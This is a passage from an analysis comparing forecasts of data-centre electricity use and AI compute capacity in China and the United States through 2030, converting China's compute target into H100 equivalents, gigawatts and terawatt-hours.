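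China's target for AI compute is harder to reconcile with the official electricity projection of 800 TWh. The ministry wants 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing in 2030, and the increase from 2025 is equal to 8.3 million H100s. At Horinger's density, these would need 17.4 GW of IT power. With a PUE of 1.25 and a load factor of 70%, they would use 134 TWh a year, which would bring the 2025 total of 170 TWh to 304 TWh. At the much lower density projected for Horinger's next building, the total would be 402 TWh. The official projection implies very large growth in ordinary computing, much more AI compute than the target, or chips that use far more power than Horinger's.

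The choice of Chinese forecast also determines which country leads in electricity use by 2030. Smith and colleagues project 649 TWh (range 521 to 843) for the United States. The 649 TWh figure is 2.2 times Rystad Energy's forecast for China, but 0.84 times Wood Mackenzie's latest.

Installed capacity gives a similar result. DIGITIMES expects the United States to keep a substantial lead through 2030 (*In US-China AI data center race, America's 118 GW capacity forecast*, 2026). Rystad Energy forecasts just over 60 GW for China, which would leave the United States with about twice as much capacity. However, Rystad Energy's figures imply a load factor of 55% in 2030, and at that rate Wood Mackenzie's projection of 774 TWh would require about 160 GW in China. Readers can therefore be confident of an American lead in gigawatts in 2030 only if they reject both the official Chinese projection and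 Wood Mackenzie's latest one.

A Chinese lead in electricity wouldn't necessarily bring a lead in AI. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which measures AI compute in gigawatts, puts China's current share at around 11% and assumes it will rise to around 15% by 2031. It also assumes 5% for Europe and 11% for the rest of the world, which would leave the United States with 69%, or 4.6 times China's share. The American lead would be larger in H100e if Chinese chips continued to do less computation per watt.
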